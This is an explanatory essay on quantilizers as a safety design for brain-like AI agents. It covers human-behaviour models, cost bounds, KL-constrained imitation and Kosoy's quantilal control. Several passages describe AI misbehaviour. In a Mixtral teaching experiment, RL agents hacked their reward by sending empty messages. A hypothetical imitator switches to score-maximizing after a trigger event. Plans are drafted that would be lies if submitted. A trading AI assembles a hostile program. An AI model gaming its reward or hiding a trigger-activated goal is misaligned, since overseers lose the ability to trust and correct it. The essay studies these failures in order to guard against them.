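People copy each other, so brains must have some way of turning what they observe into actions. The review *On the origin of the reward function* recounts a classic experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues in which children watched someone attack a doll. Nobody rewarded or punished the attacker. The children were later more likely to behave aggressively than children who had watched nobody. One theory is that a special mechanism in the brain predisposes people to copy movements automatically.

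Byrnes thinks people imitate because they want to, consciously or not. Someone may see a friend take an apple from a cabinet, learn where the apples are, and use that knowledge to get one. Or they may admire the friend, so that whatever the friend does seems like a good idea. They become more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does.

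Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) tested several explanations of imitation in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won points more often. Between their own turns, they saw what they believed were another participant's choices, but not whether those choices won. A computer generated the choices, picking the better symbol 80% of the time for the "skilled" demonstrator and 20% of the time for the "unskilled" one.

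The model that best fitted people's behavior when they watched a skilled demonstrator treats each observed choice as a small reward. If Q is the value the learner gives a symbol, seeing the demonstrator choose it changes Q to Q + α(1 − Q), where α is a learning rate. With α at 0.2, one demonstration would raise a value of 0.5 to 0.6. This model fitted better than one in which demonstrations only influence the next choice and one in which the learner infers the demonstrator's preferences. The result held up in a third experiment with 302 people, and it agrees with Byrnes's view that imitation works through what people value.

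A newer study, *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026), complicates this. In it, 359 people gambled online in groups of three. Each person chose between two shapes, then saw the others' choices and what both shapes paid. People were more likely to stick with a losing shape if the whole group had picked it. If agreement itself felt rewarding, the background colors that appeared with it should also have become more attractive. They didn't, although colors that appeared with winning money did in most of the experiment. A model that copies choices without any social reward fitted the data better than one with such a reward. Mauter and Liljeholm don't rule out a role for social reward, especially when people meet face to face or fear exclusion.

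The two studies partly agree, because in both of the winning models other people's choices feed into the value the learner gives each option. They disagree about whether this involves a general feeling of reward. Both provide little evidence about how someone turns what they see into movements, because the participants chose from the same few options as the people they watched.

The most relevant result for a quantilizer is that participants in Najar and colleagues' experiments imitated skilled demonstrators and largely ignored unskilled ones. This is sensible, but it makes human-style imitation a poor source for the base distribution. An agent that imitated people this way would filter out behavior it thought less useful, and the behavior that remained could do more hidden harm than what people ordinarily do. The designers should therefore want the base distribution to come from predictions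 of what people do, whether or not the agent thinks that behavior is useful.

One critic of Byrnes's account argues that people learn even planning socially. Byrnes's example was someone who orders a cake well in advance because their world model predicts that they will enjoy eating it. The critic suspects that people who do this have picked up the habit of ordering food early. Likewise, teenagers near the end of school look into universities largely because that is the normal thing to do. This argument relies heavily on introspection, and the critic admits to being fairly uncertain.

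If the critic is right, an agent with human-like social drives that grew up among people might make fairly human plans without a sampler. But the critic thinks people learn these habits because they want others' approval, so programmers would have to give the agent a similar desire. Nobody knows how to write that code.

### When the agent only writes

The translation problem mostly goes away if the agent's only output is text. A manager's predicted words are a string of characters, and the agent can output the same string. It has no tongue or arm to control, so it needs no inverse model. A few lines of code could pass the predicted words to the output. If the world model predicts the image of a page rather than the characters on it, ordinary text-recognition software could convert the image to text.

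The designers would, in effect, be adding imitative learning by hand. Byrnes says explicitly that brain-like AGI, as he conceives it, has no imitative learning, so this quantilizer would be a hybrid. That raises the question of what it would offer that a language model doesn't.

The predicted drafts would still be written from a manager's position. One might say that the author walked along the production line on Tuesday and counted six leaking air hoses. Another might promise to call the electricity supplier tomorrow. Both could be true coming from a manager, but if the agent submitted them, the first would be a lie and the second a promise it might have no means of keeping. The designers could reduce the problem by changing the imagined scene so that the manager is writing on behalf of an AI system that has only the records and cannot make calls. The predicted author would then have reason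 to write only what the agent could truthfully submit. This change accounts for the agent through the task description, without editing the world model.

The factory plan suits this approach because the owners will read it and other people will carry it out. If the owners also wanted the agent to run the machines, it would need a way to turn predicted human movements into its own.

### Ranking the drafts

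Thought assessors would then score the 200 drafts. Byrnes suggests designers could give an AGI assessors for its task, such as one that predicts whether a plan will lead to a better solar panel, and for safety, such as one that predicts whether a plan involves deceiving anyone. The factory's owners could train an assessor to predict savings, using old plans and the savings each one eventually produced.

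A thought assessor responds to what the agent is thinking, so the agent would have to read each draft and consider submitting it. The first-person problem can return here, because an assessor that learned from other people's plans may respond to "I do this" differently from "a manager does this". The designers would also have to lock each draft before the agent read it. Otherwise, the planner might improve the draft while considering it, and the agent would submit something no manager would have written.

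The procedure otherwise tolerates errors in ranking better than errors in any other step. The agent only needs to put the drafts in order, so it doesn't matter if the assessor predicts savings that are all three times too high. The cost bound doesn't depend on the ranking, so even if the assessor wrongly put every plan without inspections at the top, the agent would still submit one at most 4% of the time. But if a mistake in finding, querying or translating the human model made these plans ten times as common among the drafts, the limit would rise to 40%, even with a perfect assessor.

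Combining several assessors is also less risky for a quantilizer than for a maximizer. Byrnes warns against adding their scores, because a plan could do catastrophically on most of the safety assessors and make up for it with an enormous score on another. He would prefer to give high scores diminishing returns or set minimum thresholds. These precautions would also help a quantilizer by keeping bad drafts out of the top ten, but the quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on them.

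### Scoring plans for human-likeness instead

One of the possible safety assessors Byrnes lists offers an easier way to use knowledge of people. It would respond to plans that follow human norms or, more generally, consist of things an ethical human would plausibly do. The agent would invent its own plans, and the assessor would give lower scores to those that didn't seem to fit this description. The designers wouldn't have to draw samples from a human model or translate them into actions the agent could take, but they would still need labeled examples and a way to get the assessor to apply what it learned from them to the agent's own conduct.

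Byrnes offers this as a partial answer to the problem that a capable agent tends to find the harmful plans its designers forgot to forbid. A test for human-likeness works more like a list of permitted plans than a list of forbidden ones. Byrnes would combine it with other safeguards, including a way to detect situations unlike the training examples.

The test loses the quantilizer's guarantee if the agent then takes the best-scoring plan. An ethical manager might plausibly end inspections in the belief that the machines were safe, so the assessor could reasonably give that plan a high mark. If the plan also saves the most money, the agent submits it every time, whereas only one manager in 500 would. Its expected harm from ending inspections is then 500 times a manager's, compared with at most 20 times for the quantilizer. Like a penalty for unlikely actions, the assessor doesn't limit how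 often the agent does something that a person might plausibly do.

A capable planner would also find the assessor's mistakes. *Foom & Doom 2* describes a similar problem with reward models, which developers train on human judgments to score a language model's answers. Strong optimization against a reward model finds strange outputs with undeservedly high scores. Byrnes imagines an opponent replying that this is harmless because the language model just starts printing "bean bean bean", but he expects worse from a brain-like agent, whose learning would be powerful enough to make it pursue a strange goal intelligently. The equivalent here would be a plan that the assessor rates as human-like but no person would.

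In principle, designers could recover the guarantee by using the assessor to filter random proposals, a standard statistical technique called rejection sampling. The planner proposes plans at random, and the assessor estimates the ratio of the probability that a manager would write each plan to the probability that the planner would propose it. The agent then keeps each plan with a probability proportional to that ratio. If the ratios are right and the planner has some chance of proposing every kind of plan that managers would write, the kept plans have the same distribution as the managers' own, and the agent can quantilize them as before.

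Suppose the planner is biased toward saving money and ends the inspections in 20% of its proposals, compared with 0.2% for managers, so the correct ratio is 0.01. Suppose also that the highest ratio for any plan is 50, and the agent keeps each plan with probability equal to its ratio divided by 50. It then needs about 10,000 proposals to get 200 drafts. About 2,000 of the proposals end the inspections, and the agent keeps 0.4 of them on average, the same number as if it had drawn 200 drafts directly from the human model. But if the assessor rates these plans as fully plausible and gives them a ratio of 1, the agent keeps about 40. If they also save the most money, they fill the top slice, and the agent submits one of them every time.

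## What happens if the model of human behavior is too accurate, or wrong?

If a model predicts one person almost perfectly, a quantilizer that uses it has hardly anything to choose from. If the model is wrong, the agent may do things that no person would do, because Taylor's cost bound is relative to the behavior the model predicts, not to how people actually behave. Current systems are far from predicting people perfectly, yet many also produce less variety than people do.

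### When the prediction is too sharp

In an online discussion of Taylor's proposal, one commenter asked where the variety in the base distribution would come from. A very good predictor with enough information about a person will predict some action X with near certainty. Suppose X has a probability of 0.999 and q is 0.01. All the other actions together have a probability of 0.001, so even if they all rank above X, they fill only a tenth of the top 1% of probability from which the quantilizer samples. The quantilizer therefore returns X at least 90% of the time and does little more than imitate the person.

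The designers could lower q, but at q = 0.001 the agent might drop X entirely and choose only among things the person almost never does. The bound would then allow a thousand times the person's expected harm. It would also depend on the model's smallest probabilities, which are the hardest to get right.

The sharpness of a prediction depends partly on how finely the designers describe the actions. Nobody could predict a ten-page savings plan word for word, so the 200 drafts in the factory example would all differ. But they might differ only in wording, with every draft proposing that the factory renegotiate its electricity contract, and ranking them would then achieve very little.

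A reply in the same discussion notes that people choose among the options that occur to them, and miss many good plans because they never thought of them. The designers could therefore vary the person's starting state slightly and ask the model what the person would do in each case. They could shuffle a list of options, present it differently, make the room a little warmer, or suppose that the person has just thought of some random words. Each prediction might still be sharp, but together they would form a distribution. For example, a manager might try to save on heating after looking at the energy bills, or on plastic after walking past the scrap bin.

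The method's weakness is that a detail irrelevant to one decision may be crucial to another. If the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket, changing the temperature makes the decision worse. The commenter who proposed the method concedes this, but expects it to work in most cases if designers choose variations that suit the task. Even so, the bound would be relative to a person in these altered states, and a manager who has just thought of the word "ruthless" may be more willing to end safety inspections. Larger changes produce more variety but move the model further from the ordinary behavior that gave designers a reason to trust it.

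### Three sources of spread

Designers could also get variety by telling the model less about the person. "An experienced factory manager" describes thousands of people, who would do different things. But a model can also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to human variety.

The model could give a 1% probability to a manager ending the inspections in three different cases. Any manager might do this on one day in a hundred, depending on mood or what they had just been reading. One manager in a hundred might always do it, while the others never would. Or it might be that no manager would ever do it, but the model is based on too few managers to rule it out.

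An agent that samples from the variation within and between people takes actions that some person would take. But uncertainty in the model that comes from limited information about people can lead the agent to take actions that no person would. For example, if no manager would ever end the inspections, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might still end them up to 10% of the time, which isn't any multiple of the managers' rate of zero.

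Better prediction makes the sharpness problem harder to avoid. A poor predictor's output varies widely, but much of that variation may come from missing information. As the predictor improves, this part shrinks, and for one person in known circumstances, very little variation may remain. Variation between people is probably the most dependable source, since it persists as prediction improves, provided the designers keep asking about a type of person rather than a particular individual. However, the base distribution then includes the behavior of the most reckless people of that type.

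### How errors pass through the bound

A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If that distribution comes from a model of human behavior, the limit depends on the model's probabilities rather than real people's. Suppose people would never cause a certain catastrophe, but the model gives it a probability of d. The quantilizer may then cause it with a probability of up to d/q, which is one in a thousand if d is one in a million and q is one in a thousand.

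The model's errors are dangerous when they overestimate how likely people are to take a harmful action. If the model gives a harmful action too little probability, the agent takes it less often than the bound for real people would allow. Giving a good action too little probability makes the agent less useful but doesn't by itself make it more harmful. However, the probabilities must add up to 1, so underestimating one action means overestimating at least one other, which may be harmful.

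It would be hard to show by testing that d is small enough. To be 95% confident that a model produces a catastrophic action less than once in a million samples, testers would need to see about three million samples without one. They would also have to be able to recognize such an action, and the samples would have to come from situations like those the agent will face. The last condition is especially hard to meet, because people will want to use a very capable agent in new situations.

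### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study agents that learn from reward while a limit on KL divergence, the average log ratio described earlier, keeps them close to a model of a trusted person. They mention quantilization as a closely related approach. Their main result is that the limit becomes unreliable if the model is a Bayesian imitator, even though Bayesian prediction is usually the ideal of careful reasoning.

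A Bayesian imitator assigns weights to many hypotheses about how the person behaves, raises the weights of those that predict well, and uses the weighted average of their predictions as its own. This can go wrong when hypotheses have agreed about everything so far. For example, one might be that the manager always behaves like a manager, and another that the manager does so until the factory first floods, then does whatever gets the highest score. Until there is a flood, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.

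The comparison then depends on their starting weights. The theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method in which every hypothesis is a computer program and each extra bit of length halves its starting weight. Turning the program for the ordinary manager into one for the manager who changes after a flood takes extra code: a description of the event, a description of the utility function, a number related to the target score, and a fixed amount of code for finding high-scoring actions. If this comes to Δ bits, the modified program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

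The same modification works for every hypothesis the imitator considers, so when the event happens, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's prediction belongs to a policy that gets nearly the maximum score. An agent can switch to that policy while adding about Δ bits of KL divergence, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

More training data hardly helps. The amount of data doesn't appear in the theorem, and it matters only because, as the simplest new events gradually happen, the remaining ones are more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

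Training also does little to correct these errors. It heavily penalizes an imitator that gives too little probability to something people do, but barely penalizes one that gives a little probability to something they never do. An imitator can therefore be very close to people by the measure used in training, while an agent that copies it exactly has an infinite KL divergence from them.

It is less clear how serious a problem the theorem is for a quantilizer. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution can't exceed the logarithm of 1/q, which is about 10 bits when q is 0.001. The extra code would surely be longer than that. If it took 50 bits, the maximizing policy's guaranteed share would be about one in a quadrillion, and the quantilizer could raise this only to about one in a trillion. But that share, 2^−Δ, is a minimum, and a real model might give such behavior far more probability.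 This calculation is an inference from the theorem and covers only a single draw.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. One copy of the model played a student in a written conversation. The agent, which started from the same model, played the teacher. A separate program rated the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent received this rating as its reward. Conversations ended after 256 tokens (pieces of text).

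The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so an agent that uses 10 nats on a single change can make an event about 22,000 times as likely as it was. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it hadn't learned to get much reward.

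With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of these exchanges. Most of the divergence from the model came at the start, because after a few empty messages the model itself gave further ones a higher probability. The agents with 10 nats used almost their whole budget on the same strategy but couldn't carry it out as consistently.

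The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Which teacher was better? | Which was more complex or unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | Original, 84.7% of the time | Original, 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

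Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents moved further from real human behavior than from the model of it, because they found a simple behavior that is rarer in people than the model predicts.

A quantilizer that drew the teacher's whole side of the conversation with q = 1/22,000 could move just as far from the model. At q = 0.01 it could move at most 4.6 nats, which would probably rule out this exact strategy but might not rule out one closer to the model. The experiment doesn't test the entire theory, because Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But it does support the claim that a small divergence from a good predictive model can be enough to produce behavior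 unlike that of the people the model learned from.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in earlier work. It discards hypotheses with too little weight, then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. If three remaining hypotheses put the chance that managers end the inspections at one in 100, one in 500 and zero, the pessimistic imitator uses zero. When the hypotheses disagree, its probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help.

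This imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, as long as the true description of people is among the hypotheses it keeps. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to people. The same reasoning seems to work for a quantilizer. If the designers treat "ask for help" as one more action and don't scale up the other probabilities, no other action can be more than 1/q times as likely as it is for real people. The original guarantee would then hold even if the imitator hasn't narrowed its hypotheses to the true one.

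Nobody knows how to build such an imitator in practice, because the exact version needs an impossible amount of computation. Designers could train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. The method discards good plans along with bad ones. If only one of the models predicts that a manager would think of a brilliant way to reuse waste plastic, the agent will almost never suggest it. People also have to be available to answer the agent's requests for help, although these should become rare over time.

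### How well current systems predict people

Since nobody has built a brain-like agent, the closest evidence comes from language models. The best-known attempt to predict human behavior in general is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments.

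They tested Centaur on people who weren't in its training data. The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. Centaur's score means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 56% for Llama. Centaur also beat Llama on kinds of tasks that were missing from its training. But on logic questions from a law school admission test, it typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of only 19%.

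Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting someone's next choice is easier than producing a believable series of choices. This matters for a quantilizer that samples long plans, because the model bases each new part of a plan on parts it has already generated. In one of their tests, one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap halfway through. A model that always guesses "same as last time" will predict a typical player well, but it will never switch options when it generates the choices itself.

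Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama did, but adapted less when it played by itself, and in some runs never switched. The comparison data for this game came from a standard learning model instead of real people. In a card-sorting test that it hadn't trained on, Centaur made many more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had reported better results from a similar exercise, a gambling task in which Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. But a model can match people's average score and still behave quite differently. Namazova and colleagues used the same kind of task and found that Centaur, unlike people, didn't adjust its exploration to the number of turns left.

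Other critics doubt that Centaur bases its predictions on the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always answer "J". Centaur did worse than with the real instructions, but it still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the sequence of answers.

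Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained models like Centaur and removed information from 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models lost only 16% of what they had learned. Hiding what participants saw and what results they got made the models perform below chance, so they weren't relying on answer patterns alone.

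In the same study, eight models of very different sizes scored within 0.03 of each other on experiments like those in their training, but differed by 0.24 on 18 new experiments, where the larger models did better. Oh and Gobet consider the models unvalidated outside the kinds of experiments they were trained on, and add that nobody has tested whether such models are reliable in conditions that lead to more extreme outcomes.

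The sharpness objection assumes near-certain predictions, but there is little sign of these so far. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested many models on a larger collection, with 208,021 participants. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person. The training that turns a language model into a useful assistant also made it slightly worse at predicting people, and this gap has grown in newer models. A quantilizer's designers would probably do better to sample from a model before that stage, or from one like Centaur, whose extra training on human choices improved its predictions on new tasks.

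Models can predict individuals poorly, and their predictions can also vary less than people's behavior does. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, on economic games and personality surveys. The best accuracy on survey answers was 32% when a model was given only basic facts about a person, and 49% when it was given all of that person's other answers. Among the leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of the predictions was only 53% to 70% of the human one. Centaur reached 93% but ranked 18th at predicting individuals.

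Too little variety in the model makes a quantilizer less useful. If the scores of people's plans follow a bell curve, the best tenth are on average about 1.75 standard deviations better than the mean. A model with 53% of the human spread would nearly halve that advantage, to about 0.93 human standard deviations. This may affect the factory example. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used language models to repeat nine experiments on business operations, and found that the models often reproduced the main effects but not the full range of human responses.

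Drawing more samples from a model doesn't correct its errors. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that as researchers simulated more people, the mismatch with the real population leveled off above zero, whereas larger samples of real people kept getting closer to that population. In one simulation, about 30% of the simulated people answered "quite bad" to a question about immigration, compared with 15% of real respondents. If a model overstated the probability of a harmful plan by the same factor, the limit on how often a quantilizer carried out that plan would double.

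### What average accuracy misses

These results are mostly averages over ordinary choices, and an average can hide the errors that matter most for a quantilizer. Suppose a model like Centaur moved one millionth of its probability, in every situation, from ordinary actions to a catastrophic one. Its average score would get worse by about one millionth of a nat, which adds up to about one nat over the roughly 990,000 responses that Binz and colleagues used for testing. Giving a single choice a probability of 37% instead of 100% would lower the total score by the same amount. A loss that small would go unnoticed, but a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could then cause the catastrophe one time in a thousand.

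Most psychology experiments also give people no opportunity to do anything terrible. Participants choose between gambles or sort cards, so even a perfect score at predicting their behavior wouldn't show how much probability a model assigns to disabling a safety system. The little evidence available about strange conditions is discouraging. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions.

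A more relevant test would compare the model with people only on the top-ranked actions, since the agent never takes any others. But at q = 0.01, only about one human plan in a hundred would fall in the top slice, so testers would need about 100,000 plans from real managers to get 1,000 useful ones, which would be expensive. Even that sample would probably not include a plan that only one manager in a million would write.

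## Does the guarantee survive long tasks and repeated choices?

The guarantee holds over a long task if the agent makes one random draw for the whole task. If the agent draws separately at every step, the limit on harm can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as Taylor pointed out in 2015. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, later found a limit for step-by-step choices that avoids this exponential growth, but it requires stronger assumptions about where the harm comes from.

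### One draw or many

Taylor's example is a pair of identical games. In each game, the player says a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. People choose their numbers uniformly at random, and q is 12.5%.

A quantilizer that treats the games separately picks each number from the top eighth of the range, between 0.875 and 1. One that treats them as a single choice picks from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, so it might pick 0.6 and 0.95.

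Suppose hidden harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. People choose such a pair one time in 64. The agent that treats the games separately always chooses such a pair, which is 64 times as often as people do. The agent that chooses both numbers together does so one time in eight. That is 8 times as often as people do, the most the bound for a single choice allows.

Separate draws earn more on average, 1.875 against 1.667. But a joint choice with q lowered to 1/64 would earn about 1.882 with the same worst-case factor of 64. Quantilizing the games separately is therefore like using a much lower q than the designers chose, but earning slightly less than that q allows.

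In a longer task, the probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before. Quantilizing every step can multiply each of these probabilities by as much as 1/q, so it can make a plan of T steps up to (1/q)^T times as likely. If q is 0.5 and the plan has twenty steps, that is a factor of 1,048,576.

Suppose an agent that runs the packaging factory decides twenty times whether to postpone a machine's safety inspection. Human managers postpone any given inspection half the time, independently of the others, so a manager would postpone all twenty about one time in a million. If postponing saves money, a step-by-step quantilizer with q = 0.5 postpones all twenty every time. It behaves exactly like a maximizer, even though half of all managers would agree with any one of its decisions.

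The exponential factor matters for disasters that require a series of particular choices, but it doesn't apply to harm that needs only one bad action. If an action has at most a one in a million chance under the base distribution at every step, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes it at most two times in a million per step, or about 40 times in a million over twenty steps. The limit for a person doing the same work is 20 in a million.

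Designers could raise q to compensate. To keep the overall factor at 100, they would need a q of about 0.79 at each of twenty steps, or 0.995 at each of a thousand. In the thousand-step task, the agent would do little more than avoid people's worst mistakes.

But the factor that makes step-by-step quantilizing dangerous also makes it capable. Suppose a task needs twenty good decisions and managers get each one right half the time. A quantilizer that draws whole plans with q = 0.01 succeeds at most about one time in 10,000, because it can make any plan, good or bad, at most 100 times more likely. A step-by-step quantilizer with q = 0.5 could succeed every time. For a task that people would almost never complete, designers can't have both a high chance of success and a tight limit on how much more likely a whole plan can become.

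### If harms simply add up

Step-by-step quantilizing keeps the original bound if the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each step. Suppose each postponed inspection does $1,000 of hidden damage, whether or not others are postponed. Managers postpone ten on average, which does $10,000 of damage. With q = 1/2, the agent postpones twenty, which does $20,000, or 1/q times as much. If the expected cost of each step is at most 1/q times what it is for people, the expected total is also at most 1/q times the human total. The argument fails if the damage comes from leaving every machine uninspected at once.

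Taylor shows how badly the guarantee can fail with the example of a trading AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, with both equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million entries it runs the record as a program. If the trades encode a hostile AI, the computer will run it.

No single trade in this sequence is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but all the harm comes from the pattern the trades form together. Assuming that harm adds up trade by trade would therefore wrongly imply that the trading AI is at most twice as dangerous as random trading, which would almost never produce the program.

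Taylor notes that an agent that quantilized each trade independently wouldn't cause this disaster, since it would have no reason to follow the pattern. That may be less true of a brain-like agent, because its thought assessors predict the value of a thought partly from where it leads. If the agent knew that running the program would raise its score, each trade that supplied the next digit could rank above the alternative. With q = 0.5, the agent would then choose the right digit every time.

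Taylor left open whether some condition between these extremes would permit ordinary step-by-step quantilizing while ruling out the hostile program.

### Kosoy's quantilal control

In 2018, Kosoy extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of acting over time. The model has a finite set of states (situations) and a finite set of actions. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a reward. Kosoy replaces the base distribution with a reference policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, such as the one people would follow.

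Kosoy assumes that the hidden penalty works like the reward. Each state has an unknown, non-negative penalty, and the total penalty is the average over time, with earlier steps counting for more. This still assumes that penalties add up, but it allows one step to change the situation in which the next occurs, whereas Taylor's version covers only independent games.

The agent's expected cost then depends on the share of time it spends in each state, with the same weighting towards earlier steps. If people spend 0.1% of their time with an overdue inspection and the agent spends 1%, the penalty for that state contributes ten times as much to the agent's cost as to theirs. Kosoy proves that the agent's total cost is at most the reference policy's cost multiplied by the highest such ratio across all states. This limit need not grow exponentially with the number of steps.

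The best policy maximizes a guaranteed score:

average reward − η × (highest ratio of the agent's time in a state to people's)

Here η is the expected hidden cost of the reference policy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and η is 0.01. A policy with an average reward of 0.60 and a highest ratio of 5 has a guaranteed score of 0.55. One with a reward of 0.70 and a ratio of 40 has a guaranteed score of only 0.30, so the agent prefers the first. Kosoy calls the policy with the highest guaranteed score the quantilal policy. It may need to randomize, and it no longer amounts to sampling from a top fraction, because an agent may have to pass through some states to reach others, so it can't divide its time among them freely.

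Kosoy's companion note *Computing an exact quantilal policy* gives an efficient way to find the policy. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a quantity under constraints that are all simple weighted sums. The unknowns are the shares of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. The program looks for the shares with the highest guaranteed score, under these constraints:

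- The shares are not negative and add up to 1.
- The time spent in each state matches the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from other states.
- The agent spends no time in states that the reference policy never reaches.
- The guaranteed score is no higher than the average reward minus η times the ratio for any state.

The agent calculates the probability of an action in a given state by dividing the time it spends taking that action there by the total time it spends there. Finding this policy takes time polynomial in the size of the problem's description, so it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

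The difficulty is describing the states. In the inspection example, recording how many of the twenty inspections are overdue might be enough, which takes 21 states. Having all twenty overdue is then a separate state, and the agent's score falls if it makes that state much more common than managers do. But for Taylor's trading AI, the state would have to include the whole record of trades. The number of possible records doubles every minute, so the algorithm soon becomes useless. Designers can keep the list of states short only if they already know which patterns matter.

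Kosoy's result also assumes that the agent knows all the transition probabilities and can see which state it is in. Kosoy left unknown environments and incomplete observation to later work, which includes a broader proposal based on the user's own policy. A brain-like agent has to learn about its environment as it acts, so the 2018 result doesn't apply to it directly.

### Which unit should a brain-like agent sample?

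A brain-like agent plans in thoughts, and a thought can be as short as "type the next word" or as long as "spend the spring cutting energy costs". Someone has to decide how much counts as one choice, and it would be risky to leave this to the planner. A planner that learns from reward might learn to divide its work into smaller pieces, which would give it more draws, more selection and higher scores, but would weaken the limit on harm.

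The bound holds if the agent draws a whole plan at once. This is easy when the plan is a document, like the 200 drafts in the earlier example, but an agent that spends three weeks carrying out a plan can't know in advance how suppliers will reply. It could imagine 200 managers with different habits and knowledge, rank them by how well each would probably do, choose one of the best ten at random, and act as that manager would for the entire task. Each manager is then at most 20 times as likely to be chosen as before the ranking, so the same limit applies to every sequence of actions.

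That procedure is an inference, but the general agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* does something similar. It picks one long-run policy at random, favoring policies that support more of the high-reward states, and follows that policy from then on. Its guarantee can be much weaker than that of the simpler agent described earlier, which can settle in any good state it chooses.

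Whole plans are also hard to predict. Few records cover everything a manager did over three weeks, and none cover a manager handling this exact task. An early mistake in the prediction can affect everything that follows, as the first empty messages did in the teaching experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

People also learn during a long task. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a trained imitator with fixed weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can't reproduce this. Someone new to linear algebra can study textbooks for weeks, and their brain changes until the material makes sense. Byrnes thinks a model with fixed weights would still lack the concepts, however many notes it wrote to itself. A commenter disagrees, arguing that a model could learn to write explanations that it can quickly understand when it reads them back.

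A brain-like agent would keep updating its weights, so it would avoid this problem. But to predict a manager in week three, it would have to work out what the manager had learned by then, separately from what it had learned itself. If it confused the two, the base distribution would describe managers who knew what the agent knew, and nobody has observed how such managers behave.

Short steps are much easier to predict, and a world model is constantly trained on them. But a series of actions that each look human will often add up to a long-term policy that doesn't, as a comment on Sam Marks's essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022) notes.

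Designers could compromise by setting a total factor for the whole task and dividing it among a fixed number of draws. If they accept a factor of 1,000 over four weeks, the agent could make four weekly draws from the best 18% of week-long plans, or twenty daily draws from the best 71% of day-long plans. Longer plans allow more selection at each draw but require the model to predict people further ahead.

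### When the base distribution drifts

All these calculations assume that the base distribution stays the same, but a brain-like agent's world model keeps learning. Some of the changes are useful, such as those that reflect how managers use a new machine. Others come from the agent's own influence. If its savings plans work, managers will start to copy them. The model will then correctly predict that managers write such plans, and the agent will pick the best of those. Other AI systems will also change how managers work.

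Marks proposes a deliberate version of this loop in a comment on Jermyn's essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. In online generative modeling, developers train a model to imitate people, then let it act and add its outputs to the training data. If the target is always, say, the top 5% of scores so far, it rises as the model's results improve. Marks suggests asking for the work of a pretty good biologist and letting the model's standard for pretty good work rise over time, instead of asking for the work of the world's best biologist on their best day.

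Jermyn replies that this seems better than asking for a superhuman model directly, but finds it totally plausible that there is a continuous path from a median human to a very dangerous model. Marks warns in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* that, given enough time, deception could look both normal and high-scoring to the model. One remedy Marks suggests is to keep a fixed share of the original human data, such as 50%, in the training set.

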